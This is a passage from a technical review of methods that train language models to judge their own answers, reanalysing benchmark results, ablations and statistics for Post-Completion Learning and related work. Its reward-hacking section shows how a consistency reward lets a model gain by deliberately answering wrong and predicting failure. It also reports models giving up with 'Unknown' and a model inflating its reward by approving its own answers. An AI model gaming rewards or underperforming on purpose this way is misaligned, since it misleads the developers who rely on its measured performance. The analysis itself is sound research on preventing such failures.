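| MathQA | Llama 3.1, 8B | 54.64 | 62.21 | 62.45 | +0.24 |

PCL scores higher than the stronger baseline in eight of nine comparisons. The exception is the smallest model on MathQA, where PCL scores 0.04 points lower, or about one question in 3,000.

How far could chance explain the gains? If a model answers a fraction p of n test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

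$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so a typical score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors of two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The true figure is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but calculating it would require the results for each question. Using the 1.8-point figure, the 1.5B model's gain is only about one standard error, while the 3B model's is about two and a half.

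The StrategyQA results are less precise. Fei and colleagues set aside 10 percent of the dataset's roughly 2,300 questions for testing, and eight of the nine scores exactly fit a test set of 229 questions (170 correct answers, for instance, make 74.24 percent). A test set that size gives each score a standard error of about 2.9 points. PCL's gains of 4.4 to 4.8 points correspond to ten or eleven more correct answers. All three models improved by about the same amount, which is encouraging, but their gains were measured on the same small test set.

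These standard errors cover only the choice of test questions. Repeating the training with different random rollouts can also change a model's score, but the tables give only one score per setting.

The standard error on MathQA is below one point, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the 7B model's gain. Fei and colleagues suggest that complex problems require a capable model and that unstable format rewards early in training may have limited the smaller models. But size alone doesn't explain the results, since the 8B Llama model gained 0.24 points and the 7B Qwen model gained 3.21.

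The question sets are also old and, by current standards, easy. MathQA dates from 2019 and the other two from 2021. *DeepSeekMath* reported 88.2 percent on GSM8K for a 7B model in early 2024, nine points above the best PCL result. Part of that gap may come from scoring, because Fei and colleagues required an exact match in the answer field, while many others search the whole output for the result. We can't tell from gains at this level whether PCL would help a strong current model on problems that are still hard for it.

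### Ablations on GSM8K

Besides adding the evaluation, PCL differs from the baselines in the table by running supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. Fei and colleagues also tried this joint training without the evaluation on GSM8K. It averaged 64.87 percent over the three models, against 67.93 for PCL, which leaves a difference of 3.06 points that joint training does not explain.

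In four other runs the model did write an evaluation after the marker. They form a two-by-two table of average accuracy:

| | No consistency reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT on evaluations | 65.93 | 67.02 |
| SFT on evaluations | 66.08 | 67.93 |

The score in the top left cell is 1.06 points higher than that of joint training without an evaluation. In the top left run, the model earned a format reward for writing an evaluation but nothing for getting it right. About a third of PCL's gain therefore appeared without any training that taught the model to judge correctly.

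Training the model to copy GPT-4.1's evaluations added 0.15 points without the consistency reward and 0.91 with it. The consistency reward added 1.09 points without the copied evaluations and 1.85 with them. The two seem to work better together, perhaps because imitation taught the model how to write an evaluation and the reward then made the verdicts more accurate. But the extra gain from combining them is only 0.76 points, and the standard error of a three-model average is between about 0.7 points, if the models' errors are independent, and 1.3, if they all fail on the same questions. Only the difference between PCL and joint training without an evaluation is at all clearly distinguishable from noise.

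The results behind these averages also differ widely between models. Compared with joint training without an evaluation, PCL gained 5.46 points on the Llama model, 2.20 on the larger Qwen model and 1.51 on the smaller one. Simply adding an evaluation raised the Llama model's score by 2.65 points but lowered the smaller Qwen model's by 0.76. Without Llama, the average gain from PCL would be under two points.

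Another ablation used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and evaluations, with no reinforcement learning, and reached 63.37 percent, compared with 60.12 for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning alone. Fei and colleagues take the 3.25-point gain as a sign that better evaluation leads to better answers. However, GPT-4.1's evaluations also contain mathematics, which the model could learn from even if it ignored the verdicts. With reinforcement learning but no consistency reward, copying the evaluations added only 0.15 points.

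The consistency reward could also help without teaching the model much about judging, because differences in its predictions produce an update even when all eight answers are right. Separating the two explanations would require a run where the consistency reward compared the prediction with a randomly chosen score instead of the true one.

The reward curves don't show whether the models became good evaluators. During training, accuracy rose from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the consistency reward stayed near 0.9 after early fluctuations. A model that always predicted success would earn a consistency reward equal to its accuracy, or about 0.9 by the end. If the program averages the consistency reward over accuracy and format, always predicting full marks would earn about 0.8 at the start and 0.95 at the end. The results tables report only the accuracy of the answers and include no separate test of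 the self-evaluations.

### A comparison with accuracy as the only difference in reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with almost the same layout. Their model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number. The method, RLCR, also uses one summed reward, but with a squared difference instead of an absolute one:

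$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = r - (q - r)^2$$

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with the same model trained on r alone. Neither version learned from a stronger model's evaluations, so mathematical knowledge gained from such a model can't explain a difference between them.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions about several text passages, the model trained with RLCR got 62.1 percent right and the one trained on accuracy alone got 63.0. On mathematics the scores were 72.7 and 72.9. Learning to evaluate did not improve the answers in either case, but it did improve the stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

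When Damani and colleagues left out the written analysis at test time and kept only the confidence, accuracy on HotpotQA was 61.7 percent. The small difference from 62.1 percent is expected if the text after the answer has no effect on the answer.

These results make it less likely that PCL's answers on GSM8K improved because the model predicted its reward correctly. They don't rule it out, since PCL differs from Damani and colleagues' method in its imitation losses and reward, and they did not test the three-billion-parameter Llama model that gained the most.

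### The three theorems

Fei and colleagues support PCL with three theorems, which they take to show that it provides more information, learns faster and converges.

The information argument starts from the fact that an answer together with an evaluation contains at least as much information as the answer alone. Let S be what the model should learn, A the answer and E the evaluation. If I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another, then

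$$I(S; A, E) = I(S; A) + I(S; E \mid A)$$

The last term can't be negative, but this is true of any added text and doesn't imply that the model will use the information when it answers. The term may also be small. Suppose a problem has 100 equally likely answers. Learning the right one provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Learning that one of them, 398, is wrong leaves 99 possibilities and provides only log₂(100/99), or about 0.015 bits. An evaluation that explains the error can contain much more information, but then any benefit may come from the explanation rather than the verdict.

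The theorem on learning speed states convergence rates without deriving them from the losses. Fei and colleagues attribute the faster rate to PCL's ability to improve reasoning and evaluation jointly without losing earlier knowledge, but they assume this effect of training on both tasks rather than show it. A direct test would compare the accuracy of PCL and joint training after equal amounts of computation, but the results tables report only final scores.

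They derive a corollary from this theorem that learning to evaluate should help with unfamiliar kinds of questions. They cite their gains on different datasets as support, but they drew the test questions from the same three datasets as the training questions. Damani and colleagues did test on unfamiliar kinds of questions, with mixed results. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR averaged 56.2 percent on six other datasets, compared with 53.9 percent for training on accuracy alone. After training on mathematics, it averaged 50.9 percent on five other datasets, compared with 52.5 percent for training on accuracy alone.

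The convergence theorem states that the gradient of the combined loss shrinks towards zero:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{PCL}}(\theta_t) \rVert^2 = 0$$

The proof assumes the separation of weights described in the previous section, but that separation would block the transfer that PCL relies on. The assumption is also unnecessary, because standard results on stochastic gradient descent give the same kind of convergence for a sum of smooth losses, however much their weights overlap, provided that the noise is limited and the steps shrink suitably.

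Training can also converge without improving the answers. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the two tasks conflict when b = −1. Training on the sum of the two losses then ends at w = 0, where the gradient is zero, as the theorem requires, but the model answers and evaluates correctly only half the time. Training on the answer alone would have moved the probability of a correct answer towards 1.

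### Reward hacking

Fei and colleagues also claim, without testing it, that teaching the model the reward rules reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the developers intended. On GSM8K the accuracy rule compares a number with the reference answer, which leaves little to exploit. A test would need a flawed rule, such as one that gives extra reward for long answers, and would compare how much models trained with PCL and with an ordinary method exploit it. The PCL model might exploit it more, because it has learned the rule in detail.

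The consistency reward can itself create an opportunity for hacking, because a model can make its answers easy to judge by making them wrong. Leave out the format reward, which is the same for all well-formed outputs. In PCL, a right answer with predicted score c then earns 1 + c, and a wrong one earns 1 − c. If the chance of a right answer is p, the expected reward is

$$p(1 + c) + (1 - p)(1 - c) = 1 + (2p - 1)c$$

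When the chance of success p is below one half, the best prediction is c = 0, and the expected reward is 1 for any such p. Raising p from 10 to 40 percent would not increase the expected reward. The model could earn the same reward by deliberately answering wrong and predicting failure.

This calculation assumes that the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If its verdicts were always accurate, a right answer would earn 2 and a wrong one 1, so a better chance of answering correctly would always raise the expected reward. The incentive to answer well on hard questions therefore depends on how accurately the model already judges its answers.

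An overconfident evaluator makes this problem worse. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, and the model predicts success for three of them and failure for the fourth. With the format reward included, the total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The fourth rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. This correctly reinforces the prediction of failure, but it also reinforces the wrong answer that came before it. If that answer was a guess or a refusal to try, the model learns to do that more often.

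Damani and colleagues prove that their squared reward avoids the flat region. If the model states its true chance of success, q = p, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = p^2$$

which rises with p everywhere, though slowly when p is small. The proof extends to other bounded scoring rules that favour honest probabilities, given a large enough reward for accuracy. It fails for the logarithmic score, whose penalty for confident errors has no limit.

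Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, looked for this kind of hacking in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two passages at random. Some questions had thereby lost the passages needed to answer them. The percentages of correct answers were:

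| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Accuracy plus squared score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Accuracy plus twice the squared score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Accuracy plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The second row is the reward of Damani and colleagues, and it did almost no damage. Doubling the weight of its squared term changes the expected reward for an honest prediction from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so giving up gets a higher expected reward on hard questions. Training with the doubled weight reduced accuracy by less than a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some outputs were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

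Hacking was more severe on some datasets than on others. Doubling the squared term made almost no difference on BigMath, a mathematics dataset, but on DeepMath-103K, another mathematics dataset, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Without an accuracy reward, the model gave almost no correct answers on any dataset.

PCL's reward falls between the second and third rows. If the model chooses its best prediction, trying to answer never earns less reward than giving up, but on hard questions it may not earn more. Tan and colleagues did not test this reward. PCL's reasoning loss, which continues to train the model on worked solutions, may stop it from giving up. The GSM8K results show no sign of a collapse, but the models could already answer most of those questions, and the incentive to give up arises on questions they usually get wrong.

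## Rewarding correct verdicts in mathematics

Post-Completion Learning adds the rewards for the answer and the evaluation together, so a wrong verdict can count against a right answer. Researchers at Meta kept the two rewards separate in a mathematics experiment in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow each answer with a short evaluation, called post-thinking, that ends with the verdict "Correct" or "Incorrect". The model first learned to copy a judge's evaluations and later received a reward when its own verdicts were right.

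### Three stages of training

The starting Llama model had already received some training in reasoning, but none in evaluating its own output. Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training* describes how a larger model inserted "thoughts" into ordinary web pages and mathematical texts, and the Llama model learned to write such thoughts itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the Llama model whenever a judge found that its continuation of a text matched the original.

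From there the researchers trained the model in three stages, starting each later stage from the model that the one before had produced after 1,000 steps:

1. **Imitation on general text.** The model writes eight continuations of a passage. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, judges them and writes evaluations. Reinforcement learning rewards good continuations, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the judge's evaluations.
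2. **Imitation on mathematics.** The model answers problems from a set of 14,116 with whole-number answers. A verifier called Math-Verify supplies the reward for the answer. The model still copies the judge's evaluations.
3. **Reward for correct verdicts.** The researchers remove the judge. The model writes its own evaluations, and Math-Verify's result determines which verdicts are right.

All three stages balance the labels by using one good and one bad answer to the same question. The evaluation's loss has a small weight, 0.065 in the first stage and 0.1 in the other two. The researchers chose 0.065 so that the evaluation's gradient would be about half as large as the one from the continuations.

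### The reward for a verdict

In the third stage, an evaluation e earns

$$r(e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its verdict matches the verifier's result} \\ 0 & \text{if its verdict does not match} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it contains no valid verdict} \end{cases}$$

Without the penalty, an evaluation that avoided a verdict would cost the model no more than a wrong one.

Because of label balancing, calling every answer correct earns an average of only 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

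Pan and colleagues trained on verdicts without such balancing. Early in training, their model labelled nearly all its answers correct, and its verdict reward rose only because more of the answers were right. They call this "free-riding". The model began to detect errors in its answers only when their accuracy was improving more slowly.

The reward also needs a label from outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) rewarded a model's answers using its own verdicts, with the same weights producing both, so the model could raise its reward by approving more of its answers. Within 400 steps, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent while the measured reward improved.

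### Separate credit for answer and evaluation

In the third stage, the model writes eight answers to each question, and Math-Verify scores them. Training uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean of the eight scores from each score but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The program then picks one right and one wrong answer, and the model writes four evaluations of each. An evaluation's advantage is its reward minus the average for the four evaluations of the same answer:

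$$A(e_m) = r(e_m) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} r(e_k)$$

This advantage applies only to the evaluation's tokens. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model writes no evaluations for that question.

Suppose two of the eight answers to 17 × 24 are 408 and the other six are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The program picks an answer of 408 and one of 398 for evaluation:

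| Fixed answer | Four verdicts | Rewards | Advantages of the evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | Correct, Correct, Correct, Incorrect | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| 398 | Incorrect, Correct, Correct, none | 1, 0, 0, −0.1 | +0.775, −0.225, −0.225, −0.325 |

The answer 408 keeps its +0.75 no matter how many of its evaluations are wrong, and 398 keeps its −0.25 even though one evaluation found the error. Comparing evaluations of the same answer also prevents an evaluation from getting credit just because the answer was easy to judge.

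Pan and colleagues instead give a right answer 1.0 if the model's verdict on it is right and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer 0.25 if the model recognises it as wrong and 0 if not. A right answer therefore always earns more than a wrong one, unlike in Post-Completion Learning. But if four rollouts all reach the correct answer, 408, and one of them misjudges it, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. GRPO then gives the last rollout an advantage of −1.73, which makes its correct working less likely. Pan and colleagues see this coupling of answer and verdict as a benefit, because it puts more pressure on the model to judge well.

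Even when answers and evaluations receive separate credit, the evaluation's loss can change the answers through attention and the shared weights. Any benefit to the answers from learning to evaluate therefore has to come that way.

Training a model to judge its answers could also make those answers worse in the same way. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own solutions, with separate rewards for the two tasks. They warn that training on pairs in which both solutions are wrong may lead the model to write empty or trivially wrong programs, which are easy to reject. The reward for writing programs does not favour this, so the effect would have to come through the shared weights. To prevent it, they train only on pairs with at least one correct solution. The balanced pairs in Meta's experiment also meet that condition.

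### Accuracy with the evaluation dropped

The researchers tested the model on four mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered each question eight times, and the scores below are the average percentages of correct answers, calculated without the evaluations. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, but without post-thinking.

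| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.8 | 67.7 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without post-thinking | 47.7 | 75.8 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 32.6 |
| After stage 1 | 46.0 | 74.5 | 19.9 | 14.7 | 30.4 |
| After stage 2 | 49.2 | 78.5 | 22.1 | 18.9 | 32.4 |
| After stage 3 | 52.3 | 82.9 | 24.4 | 20.2 | 34.0 |
| Stage 3 minus reinforcement learning without post-thinking | +4.6 | +7.1 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +1.4 |

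The model trained in all three stages is ahead on every benchmark, by an average of 4.7 points on the four in mathematics. Its 7.1-point lead on GSM8K is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, since the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.6 points. Its 2.9-point lead on AMC23 means little by itself. The paper's majority-vote scores fit a test set of 39 problems, which would make that lead about one problem.

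The researchers call the result "a system comparison rather than an ablation", because the two models differ in much more than the evaluations:

| Training after the common starting point | Without post-thinking | With post-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on general text | None | 1,000 steps, with rewards from the judge |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematical answers | One stage | Two stages |
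| Imitation of GPT-OSS-120B's evaluations | None | Stages 1 and 2 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | None | Stage 3 |

After stage 1, before any reinforcement learning on mathematical answers, the model had gained an average of 4.0 points on the mathematics benchmarks. After stage 2, when both models had been through one stage of that training, it led the comparison model by 1.9 points but was slightly behind on GPQA-Diamond. The other 2.8 points of its lead came in stage 3, which introduced the reward for verdicts. Stage 3 also gave the model a second round of reinforcement learning on its answers, which may account for some of that gain.

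As in Post-Completion Learning, the model could also have learned some mathematics from the evaluations it was trained to imitate, regardless of their verdicts. Repeating the same three stages with the weight of the evaluation's loss set to zero would separate the effect of evaluating from that of the additional training.

### Closer comparisons

The same paper includes a comparison between models that differ in fewer ways. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same problems with and without an evaluation that includes a stated confidence, again with separate credit but this time with no imitation stage. Average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 79.1 percent with the evaluation and 78.0 percent without it. The model trained with the evaluation scored higher on three benchmarks, but 1.6 points lower on MATH500 and 0.8 points lower on OlympiadBench.

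RISE, the method in *Trust, But Verify* (2025), also gives separate rewards for solving and verifying. Pan and colleagues list its results beside their own and those of reinforcement learning on answers alone. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and those for Pan and colleagues' method come from the version that doesn't reset the reference model.

| Model size | Answers only | RISE, separate rewards | Pan and colleagues, combined reward |
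|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 42.6 |

Learning to verify is associated with a gain of 0.4 to 1.6 points, and neither way of assigning credit is consistently better. Assigning credit separately to answers and verdicts keeps right answers from losing reward because of wrong verdicts, but that advantage is too small to see in these results.

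The strongest evidence that learning to judge improves answers comes from programming. Singh and colleagues gave each method eight rollouts per problem. The baseline used all eight to write programs, while the jointly trained model used four to write programs and four to compare them. With no comparisons at test time, the jointly trained model scored 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems.

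Singh and colleagues also trained a version that scores one solution at a time, as Meta's model does. On CodeContests it did about 6 points worse than the version that compares pairs, and less than 3 points better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of these comparisons therefore suggest that learning to give verdicts on single answers adds zero to three points. A good part of the 4.7 points in Meta's experiment probably came from the additional training.

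Learning to verify could help by leading the model to check its work more often while it is still answering. *Trust, But Verify* reports that words such as "verify" and "recheck" appeared more often in the solutions of models trained with RISE than in those of models trained only to solve problems. If the benefit arises this way, it requires some extra computation at inference, because the added checking makes the answer longer.

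### How well the model judges its answers

After stage 3, Meta's model caught 80.6 percent of its wrong answers on OlympiadBench. On GSM8K, it caught only 45.3 percent of its wrong answers and accepted 95.5 percent of its right ones. These figures depend heavily on how often the model's answers are right.

On GSM8K, 82.9 percent of the answers were right. Combining the rates gives an overall verdict accuracy of about 87 percent, only four points better than calling every answer correct. When the model rejected an answer, it was right about two-thirds of the time.

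On OlympiadBench, 79.8 percent of the answers were wrong, so calling every answer incorrect would have been 79.8 percent accurate. The model accepted right answers less reliably than it rejected wrong ones, which puts its overall accuracy below 80.6 percent, at best slightly better than calling every answer incorrect.

A model that could detect only a question's difficulty would show a similar pattern, rejecting most answers to hard questions and accepting most answers to easy ones. Two things suggest that Meta's model learned more than that. Each training pair contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so detecting difficulty alone does not help the model earn reward. Using the verdicts to choose among eight answers to the same question also raised accuracy on all five benchmarks. After stage 1, when the model had only learned to imitate the judge on general text, the same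 procedure did worse than random choice on AMC23 and GPQA-Diamond.

The skill did not carry over clearly to science. On GPQA-Diamond the verdicts were right 51.8 percent of the time, which is about chance.

### Substituting the answer or repeating the derivation

The evaluations that the researchers print suggest why some verdicts are more reliable than others. In one MATH500 problem, the model had to solve

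$$\sin\left(\tan^{-1} x + \cot^{-1}(1/x)\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

and answered x = √3/3. Its evaluation put this value back into the equation and found that it did not fit. Both angles are 30 degrees, so the left side is the sine of 60 degrees, or about 0.87. The model correctly rejected its answer without having to find the right one.

In another problem, the model had to find the remainder when a polynomial is divided by x + 2. In its evaluation, it repeated its calculation of the polynomial's value at −2, got the same wrong result of 13, and accepted the answer. Substitution is less likely to repeat a mistake because it uses a different calculation from the one that produced the answer. Repeating a derivation can catch a careless slip, but a model that misunderstands the method will probably make the same error again. The researchers conclude that a model that is better at solving problems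 is not necessarily better at judging answers.

Checking an answer by repeating a rule can fail in a similar way. In *Trust, But Verify*, a model trained only to solve problems checked whether 222 was a multiple of 30. It restated the divisibility rules but overlooked that multiples of 30 must end in zero.

On GPQA-Diamond, the evaluations often compared the answer with the model's own guess at the right option. In one example, the evaluation treated D as correct and rejected the right answer, A. Multiple-choice answers usually can't be checked by substituting them into an equation, so this may be a limit of the checking method as well as of the mathematical training data.

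### The late fall in the reward for answers

In the first two stages, the rewards for continuations and answers rose while the loss on the evaluations fell. In the third stage, the average verdict reward rose from 0.28 to 0.58. The reward for answers also rose at first, but late in the run it fell from 0.16 to 0.09. The researchers therefore report results from a checkpoint of the model saved before this drop.

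The verdict reward roughly doubled, from 0.28 to 0.58, but part of that increase probably came from the model finishing its evaluations properly rather than judging answers better. Always giving the same verdict earns 0.5, so the starting value of 0.28 probably means that many evaluations had no valid verdict. If 44 percent had none and the rest were right half the time, the average would be 0.28. The final value of 0.58 means that 58 percent of verdicts were correct if every evaluation contained one, and somewhat more if some did not.

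It is unclear why the answers got worse. The evaluation's loss may have begun to conflict with the answer's, as in the one-weight model with b = −1, or the reinforcement learning on answers may have become unstable by itself. Separate credit rules out only the explanation that the program directly rewarded wrong answers for being easy to judge. Using an earlier checkpoint avoids the damage, but it somewhat favours the method unless the researchers chose the comparison model's best checkpoint in the same way.

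## Training only on checking one's own answers

Meta's model received rewards for both its answers and its verdicts, so its gains could have come from either. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the two rewards separately in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They rewarded some models only for correct answers to mathematics problems (*answer training*) and others only for correct verdicts on their own answers (*checking-only training*), then compared how well the two groups solved test problems.

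### One step of checking-only training

The experiment started from three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used training set. Each of the 1,000 training steps had five parts:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems.
2. A verifier compares each answer with the reference solution and labels it correct or incorrect.
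3. The training program discards answers that are malformed, very long or lack a single final result. It also discards problems on which all eight answers are wrong, because these are usually too hard for the model to learn much from.
4. From what remains, the program picks 128 answers to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
5. In a new prompt, the model sees a problem with one of these answers and writes eight evaluations. GRPO rewards the evaluations whose verdict matches the verifier's label.

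The balancing in part 4 is needed throughout, since most answers are wrong early in training and most are right later.

The evaluation is easy to drop because a deployed system never has to send the second prompt. But the method still needs reference solutions, because the verifier can't label the answers without them.

Answer training and checking-only training used the same problems, and both updated the model on 128 groups of eight outputs per step. Checking-only training has to generate about twice as many outputs per step: 1,024 answers and 1,024 evaluations.

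### Accuracy and length of the answers

Chen and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers to each question. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers and the average length of an answer in tokens:

| Model size | Accuracy, answer training | Accuracy, checking only | Tokens, answer training | Tokens, checking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
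| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The two kinds of training produced about equally accurate models, and none of the differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. Three of the benchmarks (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25) are contests with only 30 or 40 problems, and they make up half of the average, so each average has a standard error of up to 1.5 to 2 points.

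The difference in length is much clearer. At 7 billion parameters, the checking-only model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to recognise when a solution needed checking, so it wasted less text on checks that changed nothing. Answer training may instead have made the answers longer, while checking-only training did not change their length. Token counts for the starting models would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison covers only the trained models.

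Long outputs may also have lowered the answer-trained models' accuracy. Outputs could have at most 10,240 tokens, and the 7B model's answers on AIME24 averaged 7,053, so some probably reached the limit before giving a result.

### Scores of the starting models

Equal accuracy after training could mean that checking improved the models as much as answer training did. It could also mean that answer training did little, or even harm. The main results leave out the starting models, but Chen and colleagues give some scores for the smallest one in a test that took the most common result among 32 answers:

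| 1.5B model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.2 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Answer training | 54.2 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Checking only | 55.2 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 3.3 |

At this size, checking-only training seems to have raised accuracy by two to three points on three of the four benchmarks. On AIME25, 3.3 percent is one problem out of 30.

For the larger models, the starting scores have to come from other groups. Alibaba's own *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives results on MATH, the larger test set from which MATH500 is drawn. *Trust, But Verify*, the paper that introduced RISE, tested the same Instruct models on several of the benchmarks. Three more papers tested one of them each: *ScaleDiff* (2025) and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) the 7B model, and *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) the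 3B model. Where they report different scores, the table gives the range:

| Benchmark and size | Starting model, other groups | Answer training | Checking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 3B | 61.0–65.9 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| MATH500, 7B | 73.7–77.5 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| OlympiadBench, 3B | 24.6 | 27.4 | 32.1 |
| OlympiadBench, 7B | 35.8 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| AMC23, 3B | 34.1–36.8 | 50.9 | 46.7 |
| AMC23, 7B | 50.6 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
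| AIME24, 3B | 3.8–5.4 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| AIME24, 7B | 10.0–12.9 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| AIME25, 3B | 2.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| AIME25, 7B | 11.0 | 18.1 | 11.7 |

Minerva is missing because the groups seem to have graded it differently. The 7B starting model scored 35.9 on it in *Trust, But Verify*, ten points more than either trained model scored in Chen and colleagues' results.

On MATH500, answer training probably lowered accuracy. Both answer-trained models score below every reported figure for their starting model. The checking-only models score within the range of those figures, so checking-only training seems to have left accuracy about the same. At 3 billion parameters, the checking-only model's one-point lead in the six-benchmark average comes entirely from MATH500, and both models average 22.3 percent on the other five benchmarks. At 7 billion, leaving out MATH500 widens the answer-trained model's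 lead from 0.5 to 1.4 points.

The answer-trained models may therefore be a weak baseline. The solving-only models in *Trust, But Verify* scored 64.2 and 74.5 on MATH500 at these two sizes, although they started from weaker base models. But they had the advantage of training on problems from MATH itself.

Both kinds of training seem to have improved contest scores. The checking-only models gained about nine or ten points on AMC23, less than the answer-trained models. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because most of the starting scores come from sampling at a temperature of 1, while Chen and colleagues used 0.6. A higher temperature makes token choice more random, which tends to lower accuracy. The 3B scores from *Optimization-like Reasoning* also come from outputs limited to 2,048 tokens.

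The models may also have seen some of the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the 7B model got 20.7 percent of MATH500 questions right when given only the first 60 percent of each question. AIME25 avoids this problem because the contest took place after the models' release. The 7B checking-only model scored 11.7 on it, almost the same as the starting model's 11.0, while answer training raised the score to 18.1. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that practice at checking can replace practice at solving.

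Almost any kind of reinforcement learning might produce some of the improvement. *Optimization-like Reasoning* trained the 3B model on logic and assignment puzzles with no mathematics benchmark questions, and its scores on the three contests rose by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Checking-only training with randomly assigned labels would show how much the correct verdicts contribute.

### How a reward for verdicts can teach solving

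Training a model only on checking may also give it practice at solving problems. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the reasoning and the final result are separate, and the checking prompt includes the result but not the reasoning. If the actual prompt also leaves out the reasoning, the model has no steps to inspect and often has to solve the problem again and compare results.

Suppose the proposed answer to 17 × 24 is 408, and the model recomputes the product in four evaluations, getting 408, 398, 408 and 418. It approves the proposal in the first and third evaluations and rejects it in the others. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same as answer training would give for those four results.

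If the proposed answer is 398, the same recomputations lead the model to reject, approve, reject and reject it, so the rewards are now 1, 0, 1 and 1. The evaluation that arrived at 418 earns a reward even though its arithmetic is wrong. This makes the training signal weaker, but correct work still earns more on average.

More generally, let p be the probability that the recomputation is right, and let s be the probability that a wrong recomputation gives the same result as a wrong proposal. With equal numbers of right and wrong proposals, the expected reward is

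$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[1 - s(1-p)\big]$$

In the example, p and s are both 0.5, which gives 0.625. The expected reward rises with p for any s, so a model that checks by recomputing can raise its reward by getting better at solving.

This would explain how answers improve without any reward for answering. It would also mean the improvement has little to do with learning to criticise finished work. Comparing prompts with and without the original reasoning would test this.

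Chen and colleagues ran one test that is closer to criticism. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 1,545 problems as unfinished solutions containing mistakes, which the models then had to continue. The model trained only on checking reached the right result considerably more often than the starting model, while training on answers brought only a marginal improvement.

This is some of the best evidence that checking-only training changes how a model solves problems, because the comparison includes the starting model under the same conditions. But a model can succeed either by finding the mistake or by ignoring the unfinished solution and starting again. The score also depends on how well the model solves the rest of the problem. Giving the models the same unfinished solutions without the mistakes would separate error detection from general skill.

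### Learning to solve does not reliably teach checking

Chen and colleagues describe an asymmetry between the two skills: practice at checking improves solving, but practice at solving does little for checking. To measure checking on common material, they had the models judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The percentages of correct verdicts were:

| Model size | Starting model | Answer training | Checking only |
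|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
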